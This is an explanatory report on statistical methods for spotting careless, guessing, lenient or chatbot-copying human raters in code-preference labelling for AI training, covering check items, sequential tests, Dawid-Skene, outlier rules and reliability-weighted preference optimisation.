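Any cutoff in this range will almost always catch someone who guesses on every item. The choice matters for raters who guess on half the items, and a cutoff that catches more of them also flags more careful raters. How many flags are wrong also depends on how common careless raters are and how often the developer repeats the test.

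Adding items makes it easier to tell a careful rater from a half-guessing one. With 20 items and a line at 12, the developer would flag a careful rater 0.6% of the time and a half-guessing one only 31% of the time. With 80 items and a line at 60, the figures are 1.3% and 94%.

A pass mark given as a percentage is therefore incomplete without the number of questions. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a study on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, that admitted workers to the main task only if they got at least 70% of the test questions right. On a ten-question quiz with that pass mark, 5% of the careful raters in the example would fail, while 58% of the half-guessing raters and 17% of those who always guess would pass. With 40 questions, fewer than 1% of the careful raters would fail and fewer than 1% of those who always guess would pass,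 but 44% of the half-guessing raters would still pass.

The calculation also assumes that careful raters are right on 85% of the items. If they were right on only 75%, because the items were harder than the panel's or the key had errors, the developer would flag 28% of careful raters with the line at 28. Changing the number of items would not correct that mistake. Mixing easy and hard items matters less, provided the average is still 85%. If careful raters are right on 95% of 20 items and 75% of the other 20, the chance of flagging one falls slightly, from 1.2% to 0.9%. These figures assume that a rater's errors are independent. If ten of the items depend on the same obscure feature of Python, a careful rater who doesn't know it may get all ten wrong, and flags will be more common than the formula predicts.

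A long project has room for 40 check items. Developers in the study of code preferences by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues took 6.8 minutes per pair, and at that rate 40 items take about four and a half hours. If one task in 20 is a check item, the rater reaches the fortieth after 800 tasks. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that a small pool can cause problems when questions recur and workers identify them, so the developer should have more than 40 items in stock.

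*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, studies the trade-off between checks and productive work, but its aim is to get the best combined estimate of quantities such as prices from a whole crowd. A developer deciding about one person needs enough check items to make that decision, even if the person gives few labels.

### How much a score of 28 reveals

A rater who gets 28 of 40 items right has an observed accuracy of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 55% to 82%, using Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate it. If careful raters are right 85% of the time, the formula from the previous section converts this range to a care rate between 13% and 91%. The score is good evidence that something is wrong, but it gives only a rough idea of how much. The developer would need about four times as many items to halve the width of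 the interval.

*Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) argues that companies need confidence intervals to distinguish workers who are prone to error from those who were unlucky on a few tasks. It adds that firing many good workers can give an employer a bad reputation and make it harder to attract new workers. Intervals matter most for raters with few items. Two correct answers out of four and 50 out of 100 are both 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 85% for four items and from about 40% to 60% for 100.

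The developer can also use what it knows about other raters. If most people in the pool are right about 85% of the time, a rater with an unusually low score has probably had some bad luck as well. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the estimate towards the pool's average. One method treats knowledge of the pool as if it were 20 extra items, 17 of them answered correctly, which statisticians write as a Beta(17, 3) prior. The estimate becomes

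(17 + correct answers) / (20 + items)

This gives 45/60, or 75%, for 28 out of 40. The rater with two out of four moves from 50% to 79%, because the 20 imaginary items far outnumber the four real ones. The rater with 50 out of 100 moves only to 56%. The number of imaginary items, here 20, depends on how much raters differ from one another, and the developer should add more when raters are more alike.

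Shrinkage gives a misleading result if the pool consists of two distinct groups, say careful raters at 85% and half-guessing ones at 67.5%. An estimate of 75% would then describe nobody. In that case it makes more sense to ask which group would be likelier to produce the score. For 28 out of 40, the ratio of the two probabilities is

(0.675 / 0.85)²⁸ × (0.325 / 0.15)¹² ≈ 17

A score of 28 correct answers is 17 times as likely from a half-guessing rater as from a careful one. The ratio falls to 2.3 at 30 and to 0.8 at 31, which slightly favours the careful rater. The line at 28 thus gives careful raters the benefit of the doubt on scores of 29 and 30. The odds that this rater is guessing depend on both the ratio and how many half-guessing raters the pool contains.

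### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Giving every rater 40 items wastes effort on those who are plainly good or plainly guessing. Factories faced the same problem when they tested products. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from the US Department of Defense's Reliability Analysis Center, explains two solutions.

The simpler solution is to test a second batch only when the first gives an unclear result. In RAC's example, a type of device is good if 90% of units survive a 20-hour test and unacceptable if no more than 80% do. The inspector tests 20 units, accepts the type if at least 16 survive and rejects it if no more than 13 do. With 14 or 15 survivors, the inspector tests 20 more and accepts the type if at least 33 of the 40 survive. If the true survival rate is 90%, the second batch lowers the chance of a wrong rejection from 4.3% to 1.8%, and the average number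 of units tested rises only from 20 to 20.8. However, RAC's tables show that the second batch also raises the chance of accepting a type with 80% survival from 63% to 67%, a drawback RAC does not discuss at length.

The other solution is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The developer starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every item to compare how well the results fit a half-guessing rater and a careful one. A correct answer multiplies the ratio by 0.675/0.85, or 0.79. An error multiplies it by 0.325/0.15, or 2.17, and counts for more because careful raters make few errors.

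The developer sets two limits in advance, based on α, the acceptable chance of flagging a careful rater, and β, the acceptable chance of clearing a half-guessing one. The developer flags the rater when the ratio rises above (1 − β)/α, clears the rater when it falls below β/(1 − α), and otherwise waits for another item. With α = 0.1% and β = 10%, the limits are 900 and 0.1001.

Ten correct answers in a row bring the ratio down to 0.0997, just enough to clear the rater. Nine errors in a row bring it up to about 1,050, enough for a flag. Most raters will give a mixture of right and wrong answers, and the developer can look up the result in a table such as this one:

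| Items so far | Clear the rater at this many errors or fewer | Flag the rater at this many errors or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 |
| 60 | 11 | 21 |
| 80 | 16 | 26 |
| 100 | 20 | 30 |

A rater with 12 errors after 40 items falls between the limits and continues. The same rater would have been flagged in the fixed test, where the developer accepted a 1.2% chance of flagging a careful person. Here that chance is about 0.1%, so a flag requires stronger evidence.

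By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs an average of about 29 items to decide on a careful rater and 62 on a half-guessing one. It would need about 25 to flag a rater who guesses on everything. A fixed test with the same two error limits would need about 95 items for every rater. The sequential test saves the most items on raters who always guess, and almost as many on careful raters, who should be the majority in most projects.

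A developer who checks a rater's score after every item needs limits designed for repeated checks, not the 70% line from the fixed test. A careful rater has an 18% chance of scoring 70% or lower on the first ten items alone, and further checks would add more chances of falling to that line.

Raters whose accuracy lies between the two assumed values take longest to test. Someone who is right 77% of the time gives evidence that on average favours neither value, and would need about 88 items, sometimes many more. The developer can set a maximum, for example 150 items, after which testing stops and an engineer reviews the work. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) analyses tests with and without such a maximum. Its method also chooses which worker to ask next based on the evidence so far, and the researchers suggest that a similar method could select questions for people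 taking a mastery test. A developer could likewise give a rater whose result is still unclear the items on which careful and careless people differ most. The developer would then have to calculate the ratio using the panel's accuracy on each of those items instead of 85%.

The test assumes that a rater's accuracy stays constant, but a cleared rater may become careless later. The developer therefore has to restart the test from time to time, and each restart adds a small chance of wrongly flagging a careful rater.

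### Leniency, lack of skill and reversed answers

Two raters with the same score can have different problems. Suppose the 40 items are single programs, 20 that work and 20 that do not, and the rater has to accept or reject each one. The developer sorts the verdicts into a two-by-two table, with working and broken programs in the rows and accepted and rejected programs in the columns. For a lenient rater it might look like this:

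| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 19 | 1 |
| Broken programs | 11 | 9 |

The rater has 28 right verdicts, but 11 of the 12 errors are broken programs that the rater accepted. If 12 errors fell at random on 40 programs, so lopsided a division would occur only about once in 800 times. The number of programs accepted from each row is enough to compare this rater with others:

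| Rater | Working programs accepted (of 20) | Broken programs accepted (of 20) | Right verdicts (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 19 | 11 | 28 |
| Half-guessing or unskilled | 14 | 6 | 28 |
| Accepts everything | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always guesses | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Gives reversed answers | 3 | 17 | 6 |

The gap between the two acceptance counts shows whether the rater can tell working programs from broken ones. Their total shows whether the rater leans towards accepting or rejecting. The lenient rater accepts 30 programs when only 20 work, and may have a low standard for what counts as working. Clearer instructions might correct that, but they would not help a rater who lacks the knowledge to find the bugs.

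Ipeirotis (2011) describes a real task in which workers sorted websites into categories that included G and X. One worker correctly labelled 99.9% of the G sites but only 0.8% of the X sites, because the worker marked almost everything as G. If 95% of the sites had been G and the rest X, this worker would have scored 95%. With equal numbers of each, the score would have been 50.4%. A developer who tests raters on single programs should therefore include plenty of broken ones, even if most programs in the raters' ordinary work are correct.

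Even careful people don't wrongly accept and wrongly reject items equally often. Kaufman's programmers, for example, accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. The developer should compare a rater's two acceptance rates with the panel's on the same items, and call the rater lenient or severe only if the rater's rates differ clearly from the panel's.

When raters compare two programs, a similar table can reveal a preference for one side. The first row holds the items with the working program on the left, and the second holds those with it on the right. A rater who always picks the left-hand program gets every item in the first row right and every item in the second wrong. The same check works for length, with one row for items whose working program is the longer of the two and another for items where it is the shorter.

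Lack of skill and carelessness are harder to separate, because both can produce 14 and 6. Easy items help. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on golden questions, offer two models of a poor rater. One is the coin-tossing model with care rate η. In the other, the rater considers every pair but perceives the difference between the two answers less clearly, so that a factor θ below 1 multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. The table sets both η and θ to 0.5:

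| Careful raters who choose correctly | Rater who guesses half the time | Rater with half the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74.5% | 91% |
| 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 60% | 55% | 55% |

The two raters perform similarly on hard items. On the easiest items, the guesser is wrong about 25% of the time and the less sensitive rater about 9%. Several errors on items that almost everyone else gets right therefore suggest inattention, while errors confined to the hard items suggest a lack of skill. Real raters may have both problems.

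Scores far below one half need a different explanation. Someone who guesses on 40 items will score between 14 and 26 about 96% of the time, and 6 or lower only about once in 240,000 attempts. A person with 6 right answers can evidently tell the programs apart but reports the answers the wrong way round. The formula (1 + cη)/2 cannot describe such a rater, because it never falls below one half when the key is correct and the raters are competent.

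The sequential test would produce a flag after about 11 items on average, but it compares only careful and half-guessing raters. To identify reversed answers, the developer has to notice that the score is below chance as well as below the line. The cause may be deliberate sabotage, but the rater may also have misread the question as asking which program is faulty, or the software may have swapped the buttons. The working programs may also share a style that the rater dislikes, as happened with the AI judges in the study by Findeis and colleagues. Replaying a few of the rater's answers on the original screen and asking the rater to explain them would help to distinguish these causes.

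## Finding outliers across a whole pool of raters

Of the 800 tasks a rater has finished, only 40 may be check items. The other 760 have no answer key, but if other raters judged the same pairs, the developer can compare the rater's answers with theirs. Suppose the rater is right 85% of the time, the others' combined verdict is right on 80% of these pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the rater's. By the formula for faulty answer keys, the 760 answers then provide about as much information as 170 extra check items. This method requires several people to judge each pair.

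### Estimating truths and error rates together

The usual way to combine the votes is the Dawid-Skene method. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. It estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together, although the developer knows neither at the start. For pairs of programs it works like this:

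1. Guess the truths. Take the majority's choice in each pair as the better program.
2. Estimate each rater's error table by comparing the rater's choices with those guesses.
3. Re-estimate the truths, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates hardly change.

As in the previous section, the table has one row for pairs in which the left-hand program is better and one for pairs in which the right-hand program is better. Suppose a rater chose the left-hand program in 45 of the 50 pairs where it was the presumed winner and in 10 of the 50 where it was the presumed loser. The first row is then 90% left and 10% right, and the second is 20% left and 80% right. This rater leans slightly left, which the overall accuracy of 85% would not show.

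In step 3, for each possible truth, the developer multiplies the probabilities that the raters would have voted as they did. Suppose that programs A and B were equally likely to be the better one before the vote. A rater who is 90% accurate then chooses A, while raters who are 70% and 50% accurate choose B.

- If A is better: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135
- If B is better: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.035

The probability that A is better is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.035), or about 79%, although A lost the vote two to one. The rater with 50% accuracy has no influence because they contribute the same factor to both lines. If that rater were also 70% accurate, the probability for A would fall to 62%. A third opponent with 70% accuracy would lower it to 41%, and B would win.

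The developer keeps these probabilities instead of turning them into firm verdicts. In the next round, a pair with a 79% probability for A counts as 0.79 of a pair in one row of each error table and 0.21 of a pair in the other. *DAiSEE* (2016), a project that used the method to label 9,068 video clips for boredom, confusion and similar states, stopped when error rates fell below a chosen threshold or after a fixed number of rounds. Each round raises the probability of the recorded votes under the model or leaves it unchanged, but the process can settle on a solution that is not the best one, so the starting guess matters. The algorithm in *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) starts from the majority vote because no error rates are available yet.

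Where few people judge each pair, an AI model can supply an extra vote. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a version of the method that treats a classifier as one more rater and estimates its error rates in the same way as the others'. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) used the method, guided by 500 hand-labelled examples, to combine two AI models' labels on more than 35,000 code comments. Outside information of this kind is important when there are only two raters, because a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong.

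### When most raters share an error

The calculation multiplies the raters' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent given the correct answer. Raters who share a habit break this assumption. Suppose five people judge the same 100 pairs of programs. Four always choose the more polished program, which works in 60 pairs and fails in 40. The fifth always chooses the working program.

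The majority vote always picks the polished program, so step 2 gives the four raters an accuracy of 100% and the fifth an accuracy of 60%. Step 3 again selects the four raters' answers, and repeating the steps changes nothing. The method therefore identifies the fifth rater as the outlier, even though that rater is the only one who is always right.

Running the code can expose the mistake. Suppose the developer tests the programs in 20 of the pairs and finds that the polished one works in 12 of them. These 20 pairs become anchors, which are items whose answers the developer fixes. On the anchors, the four raters each score 60% and the fifth scores 100%. Twenty correct answers don't prove that a rater is perfect, so suppose the developer sets the fifth rater's accuracy at 97%. In the weighted verdict on a disputed pair, the fifth rater's choice then has an 86% probability of being correct.

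This calculation takes the raters' accuracies from the anchors alone, as Snow and colleagues did with their expert answers. Keeping the anchors inside the Dawid-Skene loop, with their answers fixed, and estimating the accuracies from all 100 pairs would fail in this example. The four raters would still appear to be right on 92 pairs (12 anchors and all 80 others), and the fifth on 68. Even if the loop starts from the anchor scores, it goes back to choosing the polished programs within a few rounds.

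*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* compares these two ways of using known answers when a crowd estimates quantities such as prices. The joint estimate needs fewer known items if the statistical model is right. When each worker answers 100 questions and there are 400 questions with unknown answers, the paper's rules of thumb give about 5 known items for the joint estimate and 10 for the separate one. The paper also tests a model that assumes workers have no personal biases on simulated workers who do. In that test, the joint estimate did best when almost half of each worker's questions had known answers, and it was still less accurate than the separate estimate.

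In one real dataset, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and every student tended to guess too low. Comparing the students with one another could not have revealed this shared bias.

Anchor scores are safer evidence than the joint estimate for deciding whether a rater is at fault. The joint estimate is most useful when raters' errors are close to independent, and comparing it with the anchor scores is a good way to test that. Someone who appears to be right on all the ordinary pairs but on only 60% of the anchors probably shares an error with the rest of the pool. But the anchors must include pairs that reveal the error. If the polished program had worked in all 20 anchors, all five raters would have scored 100%.

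### Allowing for hard items

As *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out, the Dawid-Skene model does not account for the difficulty of each item. A rater who gets the hardest pairs will disagree with others more often and look worse than an equally good rater with easy ones. GLAD, an extension of the method, adds a difficulty for every item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the probability of a right answer:

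P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the rater's ability and β is the item's easiness. The method estimates both from the votes, along with the right answers.

| Rater's ability α | Easy item (β = 1.5) | Harder item (β = 0.5) | Very hard item (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 55% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 52% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 18% | 38% | 48% |

An error on an easy item lowers the estimate of a rater's ability much more than an error on a very hard one, where even the best rater in the table is right only 55% of the time. A negative ability means that the rater reverses the answers. GLAD gives each rater only one number, so unlike the Dawid-Skene error table, it cannot show whether a rater leans towards one answer.

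GLAD also works poorly on items that mislead competent people. As long as β is positive, it predicts that a rater with positive ability will do better than chance on every item. That may be false for the Python function with the hidden sorting bug, because most careful raters could choose the wrong program. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, offers more flexible formulas, but without an answer key, a developer using them can still mistake a widely shared error for the truth. Running the code gives the correct answers for the anchors, so the developer has to estimate only the anchors' difficulty and the raters' ability.

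### Scores for guessing and tests of consistency

Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose answers do not depend on the truth. Their score for a rater who accepts or rejects single programs is

S = (share of working programs accepted + share of broken programs rejected − 1)²

A perfect rater scores 1. A guesser scores 0, and so does a rater who accepts everything, since the two shares are then 1 and 0. This makes the score more useful than accuracy when most programs work, because a rater who accepts everything then has high accuracy.

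Because of the squaring, a rater who reverses the answers also gets a high score. Raykar and Yu intended this, because a developer who knows the answers are reversed can flip them back. The number before squaring is better for finding raters whose work needs attention, because it is negative for a rater who reverses the answers. The score also doesn't distinguish leniency from carelessness. The lenient rater and the half-guessing rater in the previous section both score 0.16.

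The score is uncertain for raters with few labels. Raykar and Yu recalculate it on 100 random resamples of the data and rank raters by the lower end of the resulting 95% interval. This is sensible for choosing people to trust, but it pushes everyone with little data towards the bottom. A developer looking for people to flag should use the upper end, so that a rater looks like a guesser only if even the favourable estimate is low. A second paper by Raykar and Yu, *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2012), uses the score to repeatedly drop spammers while estimating the right answers.

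*How Humans Help LLMs* suggests showing a rater some pairs twice, which requires neither an answer key nor other raters. Swapping the two programs' sides the second time can also expose a habit of picking one side. The next table shows what several raters would do on pairs where the longer program works half the time. It assumes the careful rater's opinions do not change between the two showings.

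| Rater | Right on check items | Spammer score | Same program chosen again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 85% | 0.49 | 100% |
| Careful but reverses the answers | 15% | 0.49 | 100% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Always picks the left-hand program | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Always picks the longer program | 50% | 0 | 100% |

The bottom three raters look identical on the check items and the spammer score but differ in their consistency on repeated items. High consistency doesn't show that a rater is careful, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer would also be consistent, and one who pastes every pair into the same chatbot probably would be too. Careful raters change their minds on close pairs, so it is fairer to compare a rater's consistency with other people's on the same pairs than with 100%.

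Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a method for cases where a developer can use neither check items nor repeats, such as when a chatbot's own users choose between two answers. The two answers come from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, someone with care rate η prefers it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

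The users' choices alone do not determine both attentiveness and μ. A user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or attentive only 20% of the time with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of samples to estimate μ.

A developer with a pool of paid raters could use the same signal, but it is weak. With μ = 0.6, it takes about 265 choices to distinguish a fully attentive rater from one who only guesses, with a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other. The signal can also mislead, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will look attentive if the stronger model writes longer answers.

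### Four rules for ten raters

Once every rater has a score, the developer needs a rule for deciding which raters are unusual. Four common rules give different results for the ten invented raters in the table below. The panel's standard is a score of 85% on the check items. The fifth column gives the probability that a rater who meets this standard would score as low as the listed rater or lower.

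| Rater | Items | Right | Score | Chance of so low a score | Fixed cut-off | Z-score | Funnel limit | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% | under 0.1% | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| 2 | 400 | 320 | 80% | 0.4% | | | flag | flag |
| 3 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 1.2% | flag | | flag | flag |
| 4 | 60 | 45 | 75% | 2.9% | | | flag | |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 18% | flag | | | |
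| 6 | 120 | 103 | 86% | over 60% | | | | |
| 7 | 200 | 172 | 86% | over 60% | | | | |
| 8 | 40 | 35 | 88% | over 60% | | | | |
| 9 | 80 | 70 | 88% | over 60% | | | | |
| 10 | 20 | 18 | 90% | over 60% | | | | |

The fixed cut-off flags everyone at or below 70%. It treats raters 3 and 5 alike, although a careful person would often get 7 out of 10. It also misses rater 2, whose results on 400 items are strong evidence of a small shortfall.

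A rater's z-score is their score minus the pool's average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Here the average is 78% and the standard deviation is 12 points, so the usual limit of −2 falls at about 53% and flags only rater 1. The rule ignores the number of items. It also compares raters only with one another, so if most of the pool guessed, guessing would look normal. Small pools also limit how large a z-score can be. With ten raters, no z-score can be more than 2.85 from zero, so a limit of −3 would never flag anyone.

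A funnel limit depends on how many items the rater has judged:

limit = 0.85 − 1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / items)

The factor 1.645 gives each careful rater about a 5% chance of falling below the limit. The limit is 66% for 10 items, 76% for 40 and 82% for 400. Plotted against the number of items, the limits above and below the standard form a funnel that is widest for raters with few items. Raters 1 to 4 fall below the funnel.

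In real pools, some raters get low scores because there is little data on them. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated the reliability of 227 annotators and found that some had very low scores. Most of these people had simply labelled very few pairs, but a fixed cut-off would have flagged them.

If each careful rater has a 5% risk of being wrongly flagged, the expected number of wrong flags grows with the pool. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the expected share of wrong flags among all flags, called the false discovery rate. The developer sorts the raters by the fifth column, lowest first, and compares the k-th value with k × 5% / 10, where 5% is the tolerated false discovery rate and 10 is the number of raters. This gives limits of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% and so on. The developer then finds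 the last rater whose value is within its limit, and flags that rater and everyone before them in the list. Rater 3 is the last within the limit (1.2% against 1.5%), so the procedure flags the first three. Rater 4 is over the limit (2.9% against 2%), but a tolerated rate of 10% would double the limits and the procedure would flag rater 4 as well.

Funnel limits and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure both depend on the standard being right. If the panel's true accuracy were 82%, which is well within the uncertainty of a small panel, the chance of a score as low as rater 2's would rise from 0.4% to 16%. With enough items, any rater slightly below the standard will fall under the limit, even if the difference is unimportant. The developer should decide in advance how large a shortfall matters, for example ten percentage points. With that threshold, rater 2 would not need a flag, while rater 1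 would get one under any reasonable standard.

### Estimating reliability during training

In a paper dated July 2026, Huang and colleagues used Dawid-Skene estimates directly in training a language model. Their method, RGPO, runs Dawid-Skene with three possible truths (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie) and drops the pairs it judges to be ties. It then gives each remaining pair a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable raters agree. Under their formula, a pair gets a weight of 0.51 if five equally reliable raters split three to two, and 0.88 if all five agree.

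RE-PO, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, does not need several votes on each pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model being trained as the second opinion. Let p be the model's current probability that the answer the rater chose is really better, and let ρ be the rater's estimated reliability, meaning the share of the rater's labels that are correct. The probability that this particular label is correct is then

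w = pρ / (pρ + (1 − p)(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, w is 97%. If the model instead gives the rater's choice a probability p of only 0.05, w falls to 32%, and training treats the opposite choice as more likely to be correct. Training then updates the rater's reliability ρ towards the average w of their labels, and repeats this cycle throughout.

Both papers measure success with AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length, all for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO.

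| Method | Preference data | Raters | DPO alone | DPO with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Built on UltraFeedback prompts | Not recorded, treated as a single rater | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | 227 real people | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | 227 real people | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Real people whose identities are unknown | 28.8% | 31.8% |

The largest adjusted gain Cao and colleagues report is 7.0 points, for a different model (Mistral 7B) on data that does not identify the raters. With other starting values for the reliability, the gain fell to between 2.4 and 2.9 points. A simpler method that treats every label as slightly uncertain beat RE-PO in a few comparisons.

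RGPO's results are mixed as well. On a second test, Arena-Hard, it raised the score of the Llama model trained on MultiPref from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered a Qwen model's score from 78.2% to 77.1%. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each label position in the record as a "rater". One such rater may combine the work of many people, so RGPO's estimates for this dataset do not describe individuals.

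Higher win rates do not prove that the methods identified the right people as unreliable. RGPO classed 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary vote counting, so some of its gain may come from leaving out ambiguous pairs. Huang and colleagues go too far in suggesting that their reliability scores already account for difficult comparisons, because a Dawid-Skene model has no measure of an item's difficulty.

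Cao and colleagues used simulated raters to test whether RE-PO recovers known reliabilities. They made copies of a dataset, added errors at controlled rates, and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates followed the true rates closely for both one and two simulated raters. Among the 227 real people, RE-PO gave most a reliability near 1 and a minority much lower values, but there was no answer key for checking whether the lower-rated people had made more mistakes.

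RE-PO can also fail in the same way as the majority vote, because it judges raters by their agreement with the language model instead of with the majority. If the model already favours polished programs, a rater who correctly chooses plain ones will look unreliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if it starts from a badly misaligned model, although they did not see this in their experiments. A developer with check items could test for this failure by comparing each rater's estimated reliability with the rater's score on programs that were run.

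## Unreliable raters who pass the checks

A rater's score on code-based check items is direct evidence of how well they judge code. The developer usually pays the same person to judge other things too, such as whether an answer is rude, overstates its certainty or gives dangerous advice. The score is a poor guide to that other work if it needs different abilities, if the rater gets verdicts from an AI system, or if the rater can tell which tasks are checks.

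### From code to tone, honesty and safety

No published study appears to have compared raters' scores on code check items with the quality of their judgements about tone, honesty or safety. Such a study would be hard to design because those judgements have no answer key. A researcher can measure only how well raters agree with other people or with their own earlier answers.

The closest test comes from research on emotion. In *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023), 20 people did two one-minute tasks with known answers. They used a mouse wheel to follow the changing brightness of a green screen, then the changing pitch of a sound. Afterwards they watched 30 one-minute clips of shooting games and recorded how engagement rose and fell. Their results on the first two tasks predicted, with up to 80% accuracy, who would be reliable on the clips.

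The prediction was right for 16 of the 20 people, but that figure makes the test look better than it is. All ten crowdworkers in the study did badly on both parts, so their results were easy to predict. Among the ten trained researchers, the prediction was wrong for four. The researchers also worked in one room with the same equipment, while the crowdworkers used their own, which could have lowered the crowdworkers' results on both parts. "Reliable" meant agreeing with the rest of one's own group, so someone with sincere but unusual reactions would have counted as unreliable.

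Past accuracy predicts future accuracy better when the task stays the same. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowdworkers' accuracy on one kind of task remained stable over time. But accuracy can still differ greatly from item to item within a task. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability on each item in a task that involved deciding whether one sentence followed from another. One annotator was right on 13 of the 15 items with the highest estimates and on only 1 of the 15 with the lowest. These figures show the extremes for one person, but a developer has no reason to expect a rater to be more consistent between judging code and judging tone than within a single task.

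Check results are most informative about whether a rater pays attention in the rest of the work. *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* cites earlier research in which people who failed a simple attention check were also more likely to rush through the rest of a survey. But attentive people can still give distorted answers. *More than just noise*, also about surveys, treats carelessness as separate from biases such as social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

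Check items made from code reveal even less about a rater's taste or values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so showing them the same pair twice would not reveal the difference. Code items could miss it too, because all three raters could be excellent at finding bugs.

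Choosing raters by a quality score can change the opinions in the data as well as the amount of error. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts and the average rating moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency was not just random noise. The inconsistent annotators may also have had different views about harm, which the filter would have removed too. Similarly, if a developer lets only the best code raters judge safety, the safety labels will reflect what good programmers consider safe.

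Adding questions with obvious answers to the subjective task can fill part of the gap. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took four test questions from interview quotations that earlier annotators had labelled with very high agreement. In one, labelled "Family & Friends", a speaker described urging their sons and daughter to vaccinate the grandchildren. To check ratings of tone, a developer could pair a polite answer with an insulting one that has the same content. A rater who prefers the insulting answer has probably not read the answers or does not accept the project's basic standard. Almost everyone agrees on such items, so they are little help in predicting how a rater will decide close cases.

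### Raters who pass their tasks to a chatbot

A rater who pastes every task into a capable AI model and returns its verdict can do well on code items without contributing any judgement. Suppose that 90 raters in a pool of 100 are careful and get 85% of the check items right, while the other ten copy a model that gets 95% right. The developer gives each rater 40 items and pays a bonus for 38 or more right answers. About seven of the ten copiers will earn it, compared with about four of the 90 careful raters. Most of the bonuses then go to raters doing what the developer wants to prevent, which gives honest raters a reason to start copying.

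The verdicts on tone and safety that were copied from an AI model also have little value to the developer, which could have asked the model directly. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, had AI models label part of their data, using almost the same guideline as their human annotators.

Comparing raters with one another is unlikely to expose those who secretly use an AI model either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a study in which 165 crowdworkers repeated text-labelling tasks from published research. AI models' labels agreed with those of the original human coders about as well as the coders' labels agreed with one another, but the crowdworkers' labels agreed with the coders' less. A crowdworker who secretly used a model could therefore look more reliable than one who labelled the text themselves.

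AI companies' suppliers already treat this as a serious problem. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors had been removed from OpenAI projects for using AI. He obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors, two of whom said that people had been dismissed for this. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

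One of the documents instructs contractors who review other contractors' work. It forbids them to use AI detection tools, which it calls unreliable, or to use AI themselves, even for translation. They should judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not tell the person why they suspect AI. The signs they look for include repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI writing, and very fast work. One document mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors. Cox's sources are anonymous and give no count of dismissals, so the report shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

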